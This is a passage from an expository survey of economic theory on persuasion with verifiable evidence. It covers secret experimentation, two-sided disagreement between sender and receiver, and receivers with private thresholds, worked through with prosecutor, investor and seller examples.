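If p is 0.5, the optimal commitment plan recommends the product alone for qualities between 5/16 and 11/16, the bundle for qualities above 11/16 or between 1/4 and 5/16, and nothing for qualities below 1/4. Mixing some low qualities with the highest ones lowers the bundle group's average to exactly 3/4, the minimum at which the buyer will take the bundle. No seller in the product-only group can do better by proving his quality, because every quality in that group is below 3/4. The plan is therefore also an equilibrium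 without commitment.

If p is 0.6, the optimal plan recommends the product alone for all qualities between about 0.17 and 0.83. Sellers with a quality between 0.75 and 0.83 would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle, so the plan is no longer an equilibrium. In the seller's best equilibrium, the product-only group runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

We can calculate his expected profit for several values of p:

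| Profit from the product alone (p) | Full disclosure | Best equilibrium | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.759 | 0.90 |

The lack of commitment costs the seller less than one percent of his profit at p = 0.6 and about 16 percent at p = 0.9. If he could commit, he would reveal nothing, and the buyer would always choose the product alone. Without commitment, he will prove the quality whenever it is above 3/4, so the buyer thinks less of the product when he is silent.

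Shishkin and colleagues show that, in their model, every profit between the full-disclosure level and the best equilibrium is possible. They also show that the seller can reach his commitment payoff if the best action is worth sufficiently more to him than the middle ones, which in this example means that p must be low enough. Evidence is therefore a good substitute for commitment when the sender mainly cares about the best result, as in a yes-or-no decision, but may be a poor one when a middle result is nearly as good for him.

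### Gathering evidence in secret

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender who, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't know the state at the start and has to run experiments to learn about it. For example, a drug company might run several clinical trials and submit only some of the results. Chance determines how many experiments the sender can run, and only he knows the number. He designs them in secret, sees the results, and then chooses which experiments to show the receiver. He can hide an experiment entirely, but if he shows it, he must reveal its design and its true result.

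Arieli and Stewart prove that some equilibrium gives the sender his full commitment payoff if he can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing action". This is an action that would be rational for her under some belief and that the sender never prefers, in any state, to the actions used in the commitment plan. Rejection is a punishing action when the sender always wants approval. More generally, a punishing action always exists if the sender's preferences don't depend on the state.

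The paper's simplest example is a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, with a buyer who needs a probability of 3/4 that it is good. With commitment, the seller can make a sale two-thirds of the time, by passing every good product and a third of the bad ones. Suppose he can always run one test and, after each test, has a 50 percent chance of being able to run another. He uses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20 percent of the time. He runs it as often as he can and shows the buyer one pass if he gets any.

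Because the seller has several chances, a bad product passes at least one test with probability 1/3, the same as under the commitment plan. A single pass would imply a 5/6 probability that the product is good if the seller reported every result. But the buyer knows that he may have hidden some failures, so she lowers this to 3/4 and buys. She doesn't buy if he shows her any other test, so he gains nothing by using a different design.

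The prosecutor can do the same. If he can run exactly ten tests, he needs each one to incriminate an innocent defendant about 5 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the single test he would use with commitment. The chance that at least one of the ten incriminates an innocent defendant is then 43 percent, so the judge still convicts 60 percent of defendants. She doesn't benefit from the greater accuracy of each test, because the prosecutor chooses which results to show her.

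This works even with only two states, where a prosecutor who knows the truth gets just 30 percent. The secret tests make random errors, and if every test clears an innocent defendant, the prosecutor has no incriminating result to show. Not knowing the truth at first helps him because he must rely on evidence that can err in his favour.

A prosecutor with no test results has to stay silent, and the judge must acquit after silence, because otherwise prosecutors with bad results would stay silent too. Some guilty defendants would then go free, which never happens under the commitment plan. Arieli and Stewart show that when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, he can get the full payoff only if, in every state, the probability of having no experiments is no higher than the probability that the plan makes his least preferred recommendation. The plan never recommends acquitting a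 guilty defendant, so even a small chance of having no tests rules out the full 60 percent. But the loss is modest. If the chance is 10 percent, the prosecutor can still get convictions 54 percent of the time, because he can follow the plan in the other 90 percent of cases.

### Evidence the receiver cannot ignore

Arieli and Stewart's main result allows the receiver to believe anything after unexpected evidence. A judge who expects a particular forensic test could respond to unexpected proof of guilt by concluding that the defendant is innocent. Allowing such beliefs makes it easy to discourage the sender from using other experiments, but it is hard to defend if the judge is supposed to be rational.

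In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender must report one public experiment but can run others in secret, and the receiver has to accept proof even if she didn't expect it. Drug regulation is similar in that companies must report the results of registered trials but can more easily conceal later trials. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that, of 4,209 trials whose results legally had to be reported to the US regulator, only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline.

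The models differ in several assumptions:

| | Titova and Zhang | Arieli and Stewart | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender knows at first | The state | Only the prior | Only the prior |
| Evidence he must reveal | None | None | One public experiment |
| Secret experiments | None | At least one | Any number, possibly none |
| Can the receiver disbelieve proof? | No | Yes, in the main result | No |
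| Prosecutor's highest payoff with two states | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The stricter treatment of beliefs makes no difference to the prosecutor, because the judge already convicts every guilty defendant under the commitment plan. If the prosecutor's evidence leaves innocence possible, the judge can still believe that the defendant is innocent and acquit. Arieli and Stewart show that the sender can still get the full commitment payoff under stricter beliefs if the receiver can always find a suitable punishment consistent with the evidence. The receiver can always find one when there are two actions and the sender always wants approval.

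With three actions, the assumption about the receiver's beliefs can affect which outcomes are equilibria. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the sender gets 0, 2 or 3 depending on the receiver's action. She chooses the action worth 2 to him if she thinks the probability of the good state is at least 1/3, and the action worth 3 if she thinks it is at least 2/3. If the prior is below 1/3, his commitment plan moves her belief to either 0 or 1/3. But if he can still run another experiment in secret, he could find out the state and reveal it if it is good, which would raise his payoff from 2 to 3. If the receiver can't ignore this proof, he won't stick to the plan. If she can ignore it, as in Arieli and Stewart's main result, the plan can still be an equilibrium.

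The sender's loss can be substantial. If the prior is 1/4 and he is equally likely to have one secret experiment or none, Dai and colleagues' formula gives him a highest equilibrium payoff of about 1.31. He would get 1.5 with commitment and 0.75 with full disclosure, so he loses a quarter of the gain that commitment offers over full disclosure.

This problem arises only because the receiver doesn't know how many secret experiments the sender can run. If she knew the number, he could run that many uninformative experiments and show her every result to prove that he was hiding nothing. Dai and colleagues show that he would then get his full commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The prosecutor would again be guaranteed the 60 percent that he has with commitment.

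If the receiver instead sees no upper limit on how many secret experiments the sender might have run, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender's public experiment reveals everything. The prosecutor then gets convictions only 30 percent of the time. He could announce the less informative test from the commitment plan, but the judge would suspect him of hiding other results and acquit even if the test incriminated the defendant. He can't prove that he has shown her every result, because she can never rule out another.

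## When the sender's preferred action depends on the state

The senders in the previous section always wanted approval, but many advisers want approval in some cases and rejection in others. As we saw earlier, such preferences can make cheap talk informative. But when the sender has evidence, they can rule out full disclosure, even if he can prove everything he knows. Miura's 2014 article works out which equilibria exist in that case. An earlier version, with the proofs, is a chapter of his 2012 dissertation.

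### Two kinds of disagreement

Miura's states form a continuum from 0 to 1. The sender knows the state and can make any true statement about it, and the receiver chooses between two actions, y1 and y2. Miura divides the states into five regions:

- A, where both parties want y1 (or at least don't mind it);
- B, where both want y2;
- C, where the receiver wants y1 and the sender wants y2;
- D, where the receiver wants y2 and the sender wants y1;
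- E, the remaining borderline states, in which one party is indifferent and the other wants y2.

Miura assumes that E has probability zero and that the other four regions have positive probability. If y1 is approval and the sender always wants approval, only A and D can occur. Titova's set A, where a fully informed receiver would approve, is the union of Miura's A and C.

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to fund a project and asks a consultant who knows its quality. Every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She wants to fund projects above 0.4. He wants her to fund those between 0.2 and 0.7, because a project below 0.2 would fail badly enough to hurt his reputation, and one above 0.7 would take business from another of his clients. With y1 as funding, the regions are:

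| Region | Quality | Probability | Investor wants to | Consultant wants her to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Below 0.2 | 0.2 | reject | reject |
| D | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | reject | fund |
| A | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | fund | fund |
| C | Above 0.7 | 0.3 | fund | reject |

The investor gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. (Miura assumes that payoffs change continuously with the state, but smoothing the jumps in these payoffs slightly would hardly affect the figures below.) Without information, she funds the project and is right 60 percent of the time.

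C and D can both exist only if the two parties rank the states differently. If funding became more attractive to both as quality rose, each would want to fund everything above some cutoff. They would then disagree only between the two cutoffs, where the party with the lower cutoff would always be the one that wanted to fund.

A sender and receiver can disagree in both directions when the receiver chooses between two rivals. In another chapter, Miura applies his theory to a voter who chooses between two candidates and learns about their policies only from a media outlet, which can withhold information but can't invent it. An outlet more conservative than the voter favours the more conservative candidate, who could be either of the two. Miura finds that if the outlet's preferences differ enough from the voter's, in every equilibrium she chooses the wrong candidate for some pair of policies.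 The candidates then have less reason to appeal to the voter and more reason to influence what the outlet reports. If there are two outlets with opposite biases, this distortion disappears, and the candidates again offer what the median voter wants.

### Why full disclosure fails

Suppose that in some equilibrium the investor always made the decision she would make if she knew the project's quality. She would then reject a project of quality 0.3, which the consultant wants her to fund, and fund one of quality 0.8, which he wants her to reject.

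Miura shows that some statement is true of both projects but is never made in this equilibrium. The consultant makes one statement for each quality, so he uses at most as many statements as there are numbers between 0 and 1. The sets of numbers that contain both 0.3 and 0.8 form a larger infinity, so he can't be using them all. He will make an unused statement when the quality is 0.3 if the investor would respond by funding the project, and when the quality is 0.8 if she would respond by rejecting it. Either way, he has a reason to deviate, so the supposed equilibrium can't exist.

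The counting isn't strictly necessary. The consultant can also stay silent in both cases, and any response to silence gives him a reason to deviate in one of them, even if silence is already used for other projects. Tossing a coin after silence doesn't help the investor, because the consultant would then sometimes get the decision he wants in each case, instead of never.

Giovannoni and Seidmann give the general condition in *Secrecy, two-sided bias and the value of evidence* (2007). If the sender can prove any true statement, full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when there is no pair of states in which he would strictly prefer, in each state, that the receiver believe it is the other. They call this a single-crossing condition. Any pair with one state in C and one in D violates it.

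The unravelling argument depends on the receiver treating silence as bad news for the sender. Mathis (2008) calls this a worst-case inference in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*. The receiver's conclusion from a statement is a worst-case inference if no sender who could make the statement would gain by making it instead of revealing the truth. Full disclosure requires a worst-case inference for every statement that the sender can prove. There is none for "the quality is 0.3 or 0.8", because a conclusion that is bad for the consultant at one quality is good for him at the other.

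Seidmann and Winter (1997) showed in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* that a sender whose preferred action depends on the state may still disclose everything if the receiver has a continuous range of actions. Mathis illustrates their result with a doctor who diagnoses a patient. The patient then decides how extensive her surgery should be. Both want more surgery the worse her condition is, but the patient wants more than the doctor does if she is fairly healthy and less if she is very ill. They agree on the amount of surgery at some condition between these extremes.

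If the doctor withholds the diagnosis, the patient can assume that she has this intermediate condition. When she is healthy, the doctor wants less surgery than she would choose if she knew the diagnosis, but his silence leads her to choose more. When she is very ill, he wants more surgery than she would choose if she knew, but his silence leads her to choose less. He is therefore better off telling her in both cases.

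The investor can only fund or reject, so she has no such intermediate response. Miura illustrates two-sided conflict with a consultant who leans towards investing in good times and against it in bad times. This consultant resembles the doctor, so he might well disclose everything if the investor could choose how much to invest.

### The receiver's best equilibrium

In A and B, the consultant can prove the quality and get the decision that both of them want, so the investor decides correctly there in every equilibrium. But she can't be right about one project in C and another in D, because the consultant could stay silent about both, and her response to silence would give him what he wants for one of them. She must therefore be wrong about all of C or all of D. Since C has probability 0.3 and D has 0.2, she can be right at most 80 percent of the time, which happens when she is wrong only about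 D.

Miura constructs an equilibrium that achieves this. The consultant proves the exact quality of every project in A and B. He describes the quality of every other project only as "between 0.2 and 0.4, or above 0.7". Sixty percent of the projects that fit this description are good, so the investor funds them. The consultant wants this for projects in D but not for those in C. He can't prevent her from funding the projects in C, because every true statement about them leaves open a quality above 0.7, and she interprets any unexpected statement that does so as meaning that the quality is above 0.7.

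If D were more likely than C, the investor would reject all the projects that fit the description and be wrong about C instead. Miura proves that she would do no better if these projects were split into smaller groups, however the consultant divided them. So in every equilibrium, the sender successfully conceals all of C or all of D.

### The receiver's worst equilibrium

At best, the consultant could get his way in C and D as well as in A and B. To do this, he would have to conceal the projects in D among those in A, and the projects in C among those in B.

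He can do the first by saying that the quality is "between 0.2 and 0.7". Good projects outnumber bad ones in this range by 0.3 to 0.2, so the investor funds them all. He can't do the second by saying "below 0.2 or above 0.7", because 60 percent of these projects are good and she would fund them too. But he can conceal part of C. If he says "below 0.2, or between 0.7 and 0.9", good and bad projects are equally likely, so the investor is indifferent, and in Miura's equilibrium she rejects.

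She funds the remaining projects, those with quality above 0.9, against the consultant's wishes, because she takes any unexpected statement that doesn't rule out a quality above 0.9 to mean that the quality is above 0.9. She is wrong about all of D and two-thirds of C, so she is right only 60 percent of the time.

In general, this type of equilibrium is the worst for the receiver if

E[δ(θ) | θ in A or D] ≥ 0 and E[δ(θ) | θ in B or C] > 0,

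where δ is again her net payoff from y1. The sender conceals all of D among the states in A. He also conceals a part of C, written C̄, among the states in B. C̄ is just large enough to leave the receiver indifferent:

E[δ(θ) | θ in B or C̄] = 0.

It makes no difference to her payoff which states in C the sender chooses, as long as this equation holds.

The investor would get the same 60 percent without any information, and this equality holds whenever Miura's two conditions do. Under those conditions, the receiver chooses y2 only in B and C̄, where y1 and y2 give her the same payoff on average. Her expected payoff is therefore the same as if she chose y1 in every state, which is what she would do without information, because the two conditions together make the average of δ over all states positive.

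The consultant couldn't tell her nothing, though. If he did, she would fund every project, so whenever the quality was below 0.2, he would prove it to stop her. In the worst equilibrium, she correctly rejects all the worst projects, but the loss from also wrongly rejecting good ones exactly cancels this gain.

### When the conditions fail

Miura covers the remaining cases separately, but one formula describes them all. For each region, we multiply the size of δ in every state by the probability of that state and add up the results. This gives four numbers, a, b, c and d, which measure how much each region matters to the receiver. In the example, they are simply the probabilities. Compared with full information, the receiver's expected loss in equilibrium is

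at least min(c, d), and at most min(a + c, b + d, c + d).

We have already seen where the lower limit comes from. The upper limit has three parts. The receiver would lose a + c if she always chose y2 and b + d if she always chose y1. She can do either whatever the sender tells her, so she never loses more than the smaller of the two. She also never loses more than c + d, because she is always right in A and B.

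The sender can always push her loss up to this limit. If she would choose y1 without information, he conceals all of D among the states where she chooses y1, and as much of C as he can among the states in B. If she would choose y2 without information, he does the reverse. The worst equilibrium then depends on which regions are large enough to conceal others:

| Can A conceal all of D (a ≥ d)? | Can B conceal all of C (b ≥ c)? | What happens in the worst equilibrium | Receiver's payoff compared with no information |
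|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The sender gets his way in every state | Higher, apart from ties |
| Yes | No | The sender gets his way except in part of C | The same |
| No | Yes | The sender gets his way except in part of D | The same |
| No | No | As in one of the two rows above, depending on what she would do without information | The same |

For example, if the probabilities of A, B, C and D were 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the investor would be right half the time without information. The consultant could get the decision he wants on every project by saying "between 0.2 and 0.7" or the equivalent for the new regions, and the investor would then be right 60 percent of the time. The 2014 article focuses on cases in which the sender can't withhold this much information.

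Cheap talk is informative only under the conditions in the first row, where it leads to the same outcome as evidence. So, apart from ties, the receiver's payoff in her worst equilibrium with evidence equals her payoff in the best equilibrium with cheap talk. An investor who can ask for proof is never worse off than one who has to rely on the consultant's opinion, but she may be no better off.

### Every value in between

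Miura's main theorem is that the receiver can get any payoff between her worst and her best in equilibrium. In the example, suppose the consultant starts from the worst equilibrium and conceals less and less of C. If he lowers the upper limit from 0.9 to 0.8, his message becomes "below 0.2, or between 0.7 and 0.8". Bad projects now outnumber good ones in this group, so the investor strictly prefers to reject it. She wrongly rejects only 10 percent of all projects instead of 20, and is right 70 percent of the time. As the upper limit falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the share of right decisions rises continuously from 60 to 80 percent, because no single quality has positive probability.

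In some games the sender has to conceal all of C and part of D to produce the lower payoffs, and all of D and part of C to produce the higher ones. Miura shows that there is no gap between the two ranges.

The same payoff can come from very different outcomes. In the equilibrium just described, the investor funds 70 percent of projects and is right 70 percent of the time. In another equilibrium, the consultant proves the quality of projects in A and says nothing about the rest, and the investor funds only the projects in A, which make up 30 percent of all projects. She is again right 70 percent of the time. A founder with a project of quality 0.9 gets funding in the first equilibrium but not in the second.

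### What commitment would add

If the consultant also gets 1 when he gets his way and 0 otherwise, then the decision on every project in C or D pleases exactly one of the two parties. The worst equilibrium for the investor is therefore the best for the consultant, who gets his way 90 percent of the time. He couldn't do better with commitment, because the investor already gets only what she would get without information.

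In the previous section, a sender who always wanted approval could match his commitment payoff whenever there were two actions and a continuum of states. This is no longer true when his preferred action depends on the state. Suppose the consultant's preference changes at 0.2 and 0.7, and his stake in a project is proportional to its distance from the nearer of these points. With commitment, he would recommend funding projects between 0.25 and 0.75 and rejecting all others. He would recommend rejecting equal numbers of good and bad projects, each a quarter of the total, so the investor would be just willing to reject. The consultant would get the action he doesn't want only between 0.2 and 0.25 and between 0.7 and 0.75, where his stake is small.

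This plan isn't an equilibrium without commitment. It requires the investor to reject a project of quality 0.22 and fund one of quality 0.72, and the consultant wants the opposite in both cases. If he stayed silent about both, he would gain in at least one. Without commitment, he has to give up either the whole range from 0.7 to 0.8 or the whole range from 0.2 to 0.3. Either way, he loses twice as much as he does under the plan with commitment, because he has more at stake when the quality is further from the point where his preference changes.

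### The general characterisation

Forges and Koessler answer a broader question in *Long Persuasion Games*. They describe all the payoffs that Nash equilibria can produce for any finite number of states and actions and any preferences, when both players can choose randomly.

The method is related to concavification. It uses a graph that shows, for each belief the receiver might hold, the payoffs that can result if she acts on it without further communication: the sender's payoff in each state and her own expected payoff. Each equilibrium is an average of points on this graph whose beliefs average to the prior. But the points can't be chosen freely, because a sender who knows the state will only send the messages that are best for him. His payoff in a given state must therefore be the same at every point he can reach in that state. It must also be at least the payoff the receiver could hold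 him to by punishing him.

With cheap talk, the sender can reach every point in every state. With evidence, the sender cannot, for example, send a message in the first state that proves the state is not the first one. His payoff in the first state therefore does not restrict the point that message leads to, so evidence makes more equilibria possible.

Forges and Koessler's leading example has two equally likely states and five actions. The expert's payoffs and the decision-maker's expected payoff are:

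| Equilibrium | Expert, state 1 | Expert, state 2 | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing revealed | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Everything revealed | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Proof shown at random | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Several rounds of talk and proof | 3 | 3 | 8.3 |

With cheap talk alone, only the first row is possible. In the third row, the expert proves state 1 a third of the time when it is true and otherwise stays silent. He always stays silent in state 2. After silence, the decision-maker gives state 1 a probability of 2/5, which leaves her indifferent between two actions worth 3 and 0 to the expert. She chooses the action worth 3 two-thirds of the time, so silence is worth 2 to him on average, the same as proving state 1.

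The outcome in the last row requires a conversation, because neither proof nor an unproven hint is enough alone. The expert begins with a hint that points to the true state three-quarters of the time. If it points to state 2, the decision-maker chooses an action that gives him 3 in either state. If it points to state 1, they toss a coin together. After heads, she acts on the hint, which gives him 4 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. After tails, he proves the state, which gives him 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. His average after this hint is 3 in either state, the same as after the other hint, so he has no reason to mislead her more often than planned.

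Miura observes that with this generality it is hard to tell from the geometry how much information the receiver gets or how that depends on the players' preferences. He can say much more about his own narrower model. He considers only equilibria without randomisation, but with two actions this restriction doesn't affect the range of the receiver's payoffs, apart from ties. However the players randomise, and however many rounds they talk for, the investor can still ignore the consultant, and the consultant can still prove the quality when they agree, so her loss has the same upper limit as before. The consultant can also stay silent throughout about any project in C or D, so she must fund projects in D at least as often as projects in C, which leaves the lower limit unchanged too.

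Forges and Koessler's Nash equilibria also include some that Miura excludes. In the first row of the table, the expert could prove the state, but the decision-maker would ignore the proof, even though another action would then be better for her. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Miura uses, rules this out.

### What the result depends on

The continuum of states matters more than the restriction on randomising. Suppose the investor's problem had only four states, one for each region, with the same probabilities as before. The consultant could no longer hide two-thirds of C among the projects in B, because he could not prove any difference between one project in C and another. The investor would be right either 80 percent of the time, when she funds everything outside B, or 70 percent of the time, when she funds only A. The equilibrium in which she gains nothing from the consultant would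 disappear. As with the drug company in the previous section, extra provable detail can help the sender even if the receiver doesn't care about it.

Miura also assumes that the sender can prove any true statement. Lanzi and Mathis (2008) study an expert who reports on a project and can hide favourable information but can't exaggerate. He and the decision-maker disagree only about projects of medium quality. If he could prove everything, full disclosure would be possible by Giovannoni and Seidmann's condition, because all the disagreement is in one direction. With the weaker evidence, according to Mathis's summary, full disclosure is possible only if the expert is more eager to go ahead than the decision-maker. An eager expert wants to make a medium project look better but has no evidence to do it with. A reluctant expert can make it look worse by leaving out its merits, since an expert with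 a truly bad project can't prove that he has left nothing out.

Mathis generalises this into a second requirement for full disclosure, alongside worst-case inferences. In each state s, the sender must be able to prove enough to rule out every other state t in which he would want the receiver to believe that the state is s. In *How to consult an expert?*, Lanzi and Mathis (2009) instead link the evidence to the expert's knowledge, so that he can prove more when his information is more precise. Miura's consultant knows the quality exactly and can prove it exactly.

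The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. The consultant prefers the one in which the investor is right 60 percent of the time, and the investor prefers the one in which she is right 80 percent of the time. As in the previous section, ruling out implausible beliefs eliminates neither equilibrium, because the investor's scepticism is reasonable in both. After an unexpected statement, she suspects only projects on which the consultant wouldn't otherwise get the decision he wants. These are the projects above 0.9 in the first equilibrium and all of C in the second.

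## What the receiver gains from a private threshold or from setting the rules

When the sender knows the receiver's threshold and always wants approval, his best information structure leaves her no better off than she would be without it. She can do better if he doesn't know her threshold, or if she sets the rules before he decides what to show her.

### An unknown threshold

Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know which of two judges will hear his case. The lenient judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and the strict one only if it is at least 0.8. The two judges are equally likely, and the prior is again 0.3.

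If he aims at the lenient judge, he can produce a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6. But that posterior persuades only her, so he expects a conviction 30 percent of the time. If he aims at the strict judge, he can produce a posterior of 0.8, which persuades both judges, with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. He therefore aims at 0.8 and gets a conviction 37.5 percent of the time.

Of 100 defendants, either judge then convicts 30 who are guilty and 7.5 who are innocent. The strict judge gains nothing, because she considers a wrongful conviction four times as bad as a rightful one is good. The lenient judge is right 92.5 percent of the time instead of 70, because the prosecutor has to prepare for a judge who is harder to convince.

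The lenient judge gains only if strict judges are common enough. If the judge is lenient with probability p, aiming at 0.5 gives the prosecutor 0.6p, which exceeds 0.375 when p is above 0.625. He then ignores the strict judge, who acquits everyone, and the lenient judge is again right only 70 percent of the time.

A prosecutor who doesn't know how likely he is to face each judge can choose the investigation with the best guarantee. That means aiming at 0.8, because aiming at 0.5 might win him nothing. He might instead minimise his largest possible regret, the difference between what he gets and what he could have got if he had known the judge. To do this he mixes the two aims, producing a posterior of 0.5 about 22 percent of the time and 0.8 about 23 percent of the time. His regret is then 0.14 with either judge, and the lenient judge still gains, though less than before.

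### Asking the receiver for her threshold

If the prosecutor let each judge choose between the 0.5 investigation, meant for lenient judges, and the 0.8 investigation, meant for strict ones, a lenient judge would claim to be strict, because the 0.8 investigation is more useful to her.

We can check that no other pair of investigations helps him. Suppose a judge with threshold t values a rightful conviction at 1 − t and a wrongful one at −t. If she convicts a share q of all defendants, and a share g of all defendants are both guilty and convicted, her gain is g − tq. Let q_L and q_H be the conviction rates of the lenient and the strict judge.

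The lenient judge's gain is at most 0.3 − 0.5q_L, because only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. If she took the strict judge's investigation instead, she would gain at least 0.3q_H, since the strict judge doesn't lose by using it and the lenient judge values each conviction 0.3 more. She will choose her own investigation only if

0.5q_L + 0.3q_H ≤ 0.3.

If each judge prefers her own investigation, the strict judge also can't convict more often than the lenient one. Under these two conditions, the average conviction rate is highest when both judges convict at a rate of 0.375, which the single investigation already achieves.

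*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. In its model, the receiver has two actions and a private threshold r that is independent of the state ω. She gains ω − r by approving, and the sender cares about her approval and possibly her payoff. With one public experiment, the sender can achieve any outcome that he could achieve by asking for her threshold and tailoring the information to her answer.

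The proof uses the receiver's expected payoff as a function of her threshold r. This function must be convex, because each type of receiver chooses the best of several options whose values fall linearly in r. It must also lie between her payoffs with no information and with full information. Kolotilin and colleagues show that any function meeting these conditions can be produced by a public experiment. The slope of the function gives the probability that each type approves, so it also determines the sender's payoff.

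The equivalence can fail if the receiver has more than two actions or if her payoff isn't linear in the state.

### Hiding the best or the worst states

With many possible thresholds, the sender's best experiment often has a simple form. Let g(m) be the density of receivers whose threshold is exactly m, and suppose the sender values each approval at 1 and puts a constant weight ρ on the receiver's payoff. If his evidence leads her to expect a state of m, the second derivative of his payoff is

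g(m) · (g′(m) / g(m) + ρ).

Where this expression is positive, he gains from spreading her expectations apart, and where it is negative, he gains from pooling states. If g′/g falls as m rises, the expression can change sign only from positive to negative. He then reveals the low states exactly and pools all the high ones, which Kolotilin and colleagues call upper censorship. If g′/g rises instead, he pools the low states and reveals the high ones.

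A density g is log-concave if g′/g never rises, as with the normal and uniform densities. Kolotilin and colleagues show that upper censorship is optimal for every prior and every weight on the receiver's payoff exactly when the density of thresholds is log-concave.

In the earlier advertising example, every consumer needed an expected quality of 0.7 to buy. Suppose instead that consumers' thresholds range from 0 to 1, with a density that rises linearly to a peak at 0.5 and then falls symmetrically. On average, half of consumers buy whether the firm reveals nothing or everything. The firm does best to reveal the exact quality when it is below about 0.23 and otherwise to say only that it is higher. When consumers hear only that quality is higher, they expect 0.61 and 70 percent of them buy, which brings average sales to 55 percent. Consumers get about 55 percent of the gain that full disclosure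 would give them.

The sender discloses more if his interests move closer to the receiver's, or if every type of receiver becomes harder to persuade. Kolotilin and colleagues apply this to a government that controls the media. Under certain conditions, its best policy is to permit every sufficiently loyal outlet and ban the rest. The government gains nothing more if it can also restrict each citizen to one outlet of her choice, because that would only let it tailor information to her type.

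### Private evidence

A receiver may also have private evidence about the state, which changes how easily the sender can convince her. Kolotilin (2011), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, found that better evidence does not necessarily help the receiver or hurt the sender.

We can see this in the prosecutor's case. Suppose the judge's threshold is 0.5 and she privately runs a test that is right with the same probability for guilty and innocent defendants. The prosecutor knows how accurate the test is but never sees its result. His best investigation then leads to these outcomes:

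| Accuracy of the judge's own test | Conviction rate | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (useless) | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 90% |

When the judge's test is weak, the prosecutor produces evidence strong enough to get a conviction even if her test points to innocence, which makes his evidence more useful to her. Once her test is more than about 71 percent accurate, he changes his approach. At 75 percent, his investigation usually lowers the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.25, still just high enough for her to convict if her test points to guilt. One time in ten it raises the probability to 0.75, and she convicts whatever her test result. Neither result improves her decisions, so she is right only as often as with her own test alone. A judge with a 70 percent accurate test would therefore be worse off with a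 slightly better one.

Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study a receiver with private evidence about a project whose quality can take many values. Under the sender's best plan, each type of receiver accepts the project on an interval of qualities. A more optimistic type's interval contains that of a less optimistic type, so a pessimist may reject some of the best projects.

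This happens because a message can mix excellent projects with poor ones. Suppose the receiver gains 2 from an excellent project and loses 1 from a poor one. An optimist who hears "excellent or poor" and thinks the two are equally likely expects to gain 0.5, so she accepts. A pessimist who thinks poor is three times as likely expects to lose 0.25, so she rejects, even when the project is excellent. The sender can keep middling projects for a message that convinces both. Guo and Shmaya find that the sender can't improve on this plan by asking the receiver for her type, which is also true in the model of Kolotilin and colleagues. *Optimal discriminatory disclosure* (Guo, Hao and Shi, 2025) finds nested intervals again, under some conditions, for a seller who also sets prices and faces two types of buyer.

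### How much the sender must not know

The receiver gains very little if the sender is only slightly uncertain about the receiver's threshold. If the prosecutor knows only that the judge's threshold is between 0.49 and 0.51, he can plan for a threshold of 0.51 and get convictions 58.8 percent of the time. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 is then right 71.2 percent of the time instead of 70.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* shows that this is typical of games with finitely many states and actions. The sender's payoff is insensitive to slight uncertainty about the receiver's preferences exactly when it doesn't depend on how she breaks ties. This holds whether he maximises his guaranteed payoff or minimises his largest regret. As we saw earlier, her tie-breaking matters only for exceptional preferences.

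The exceptions include cases like the factory inspector's, where a slight preference for or against inspecting sound factories changed the owner's payoff by about half a unit. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* also notes that no single level of uncertainty is small enough for every game. But for a yes-or-no decision with a good and a bad state, the receiver seems to gain much only if the sender is uncertain over a wide range of thresholds.

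### Committing to a stricter standard

A receiver who can set the rules first can gain even when the sender knows her threshold. If the judge announces that she will convict only when guilt is certain, and the prosecutor believes her, he does best by revealing the truth, which gets him convictions 30 percent of the time. Announcing a standard of 0.8 would affect him just as facing the strict judge does.

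But her own threshold is still 0.5, so if the prosecutor presents evidence that makes guilt 60 percent likely, she will want to convict despite her announcement. A prosecutor who expects this will ignore the announcement and run his usual investigation.

Limits on what the sender can prove can solve this problem for her. In Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the sender investigates in secret, at no cost, and what he learns about the state determines which messages he can send. Suppose the prosecutor can prove that the probability of guilt is at least z, for one fixed value of z, but can't prove anything else. The results are:

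| What the prosecutor can prove (z) | Conviction rate | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.4 | 0 | 70% |
| At least 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| At least 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| At least 0.8 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| Certain guilt | 30% | 100% |

If z is 0.6, the prosecutor has no reason to look for evidence stronger than that. If the judge took the message "at least 0.6" to mean 0.8 on average, the prosecutor could secretly run a weaker investigation that reached 0.6 more often and send the same message. In equilibrium, the message must therefore mean exactly 0.6. Escudé shows that this reasoning holds whenever the sender can prove something that earns him more than silence at the prior, even if the receiver interprets it as sceptically as possible. The receiver then learns everything the sender has found out, but the sender chooses to find out only as much as he needs.

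When z is 0.4, the judge is unwilling to convict even if the prosecutor proves his claim. The prosecutor can't prove anything stronger, so he is no better off than with cheap talk.

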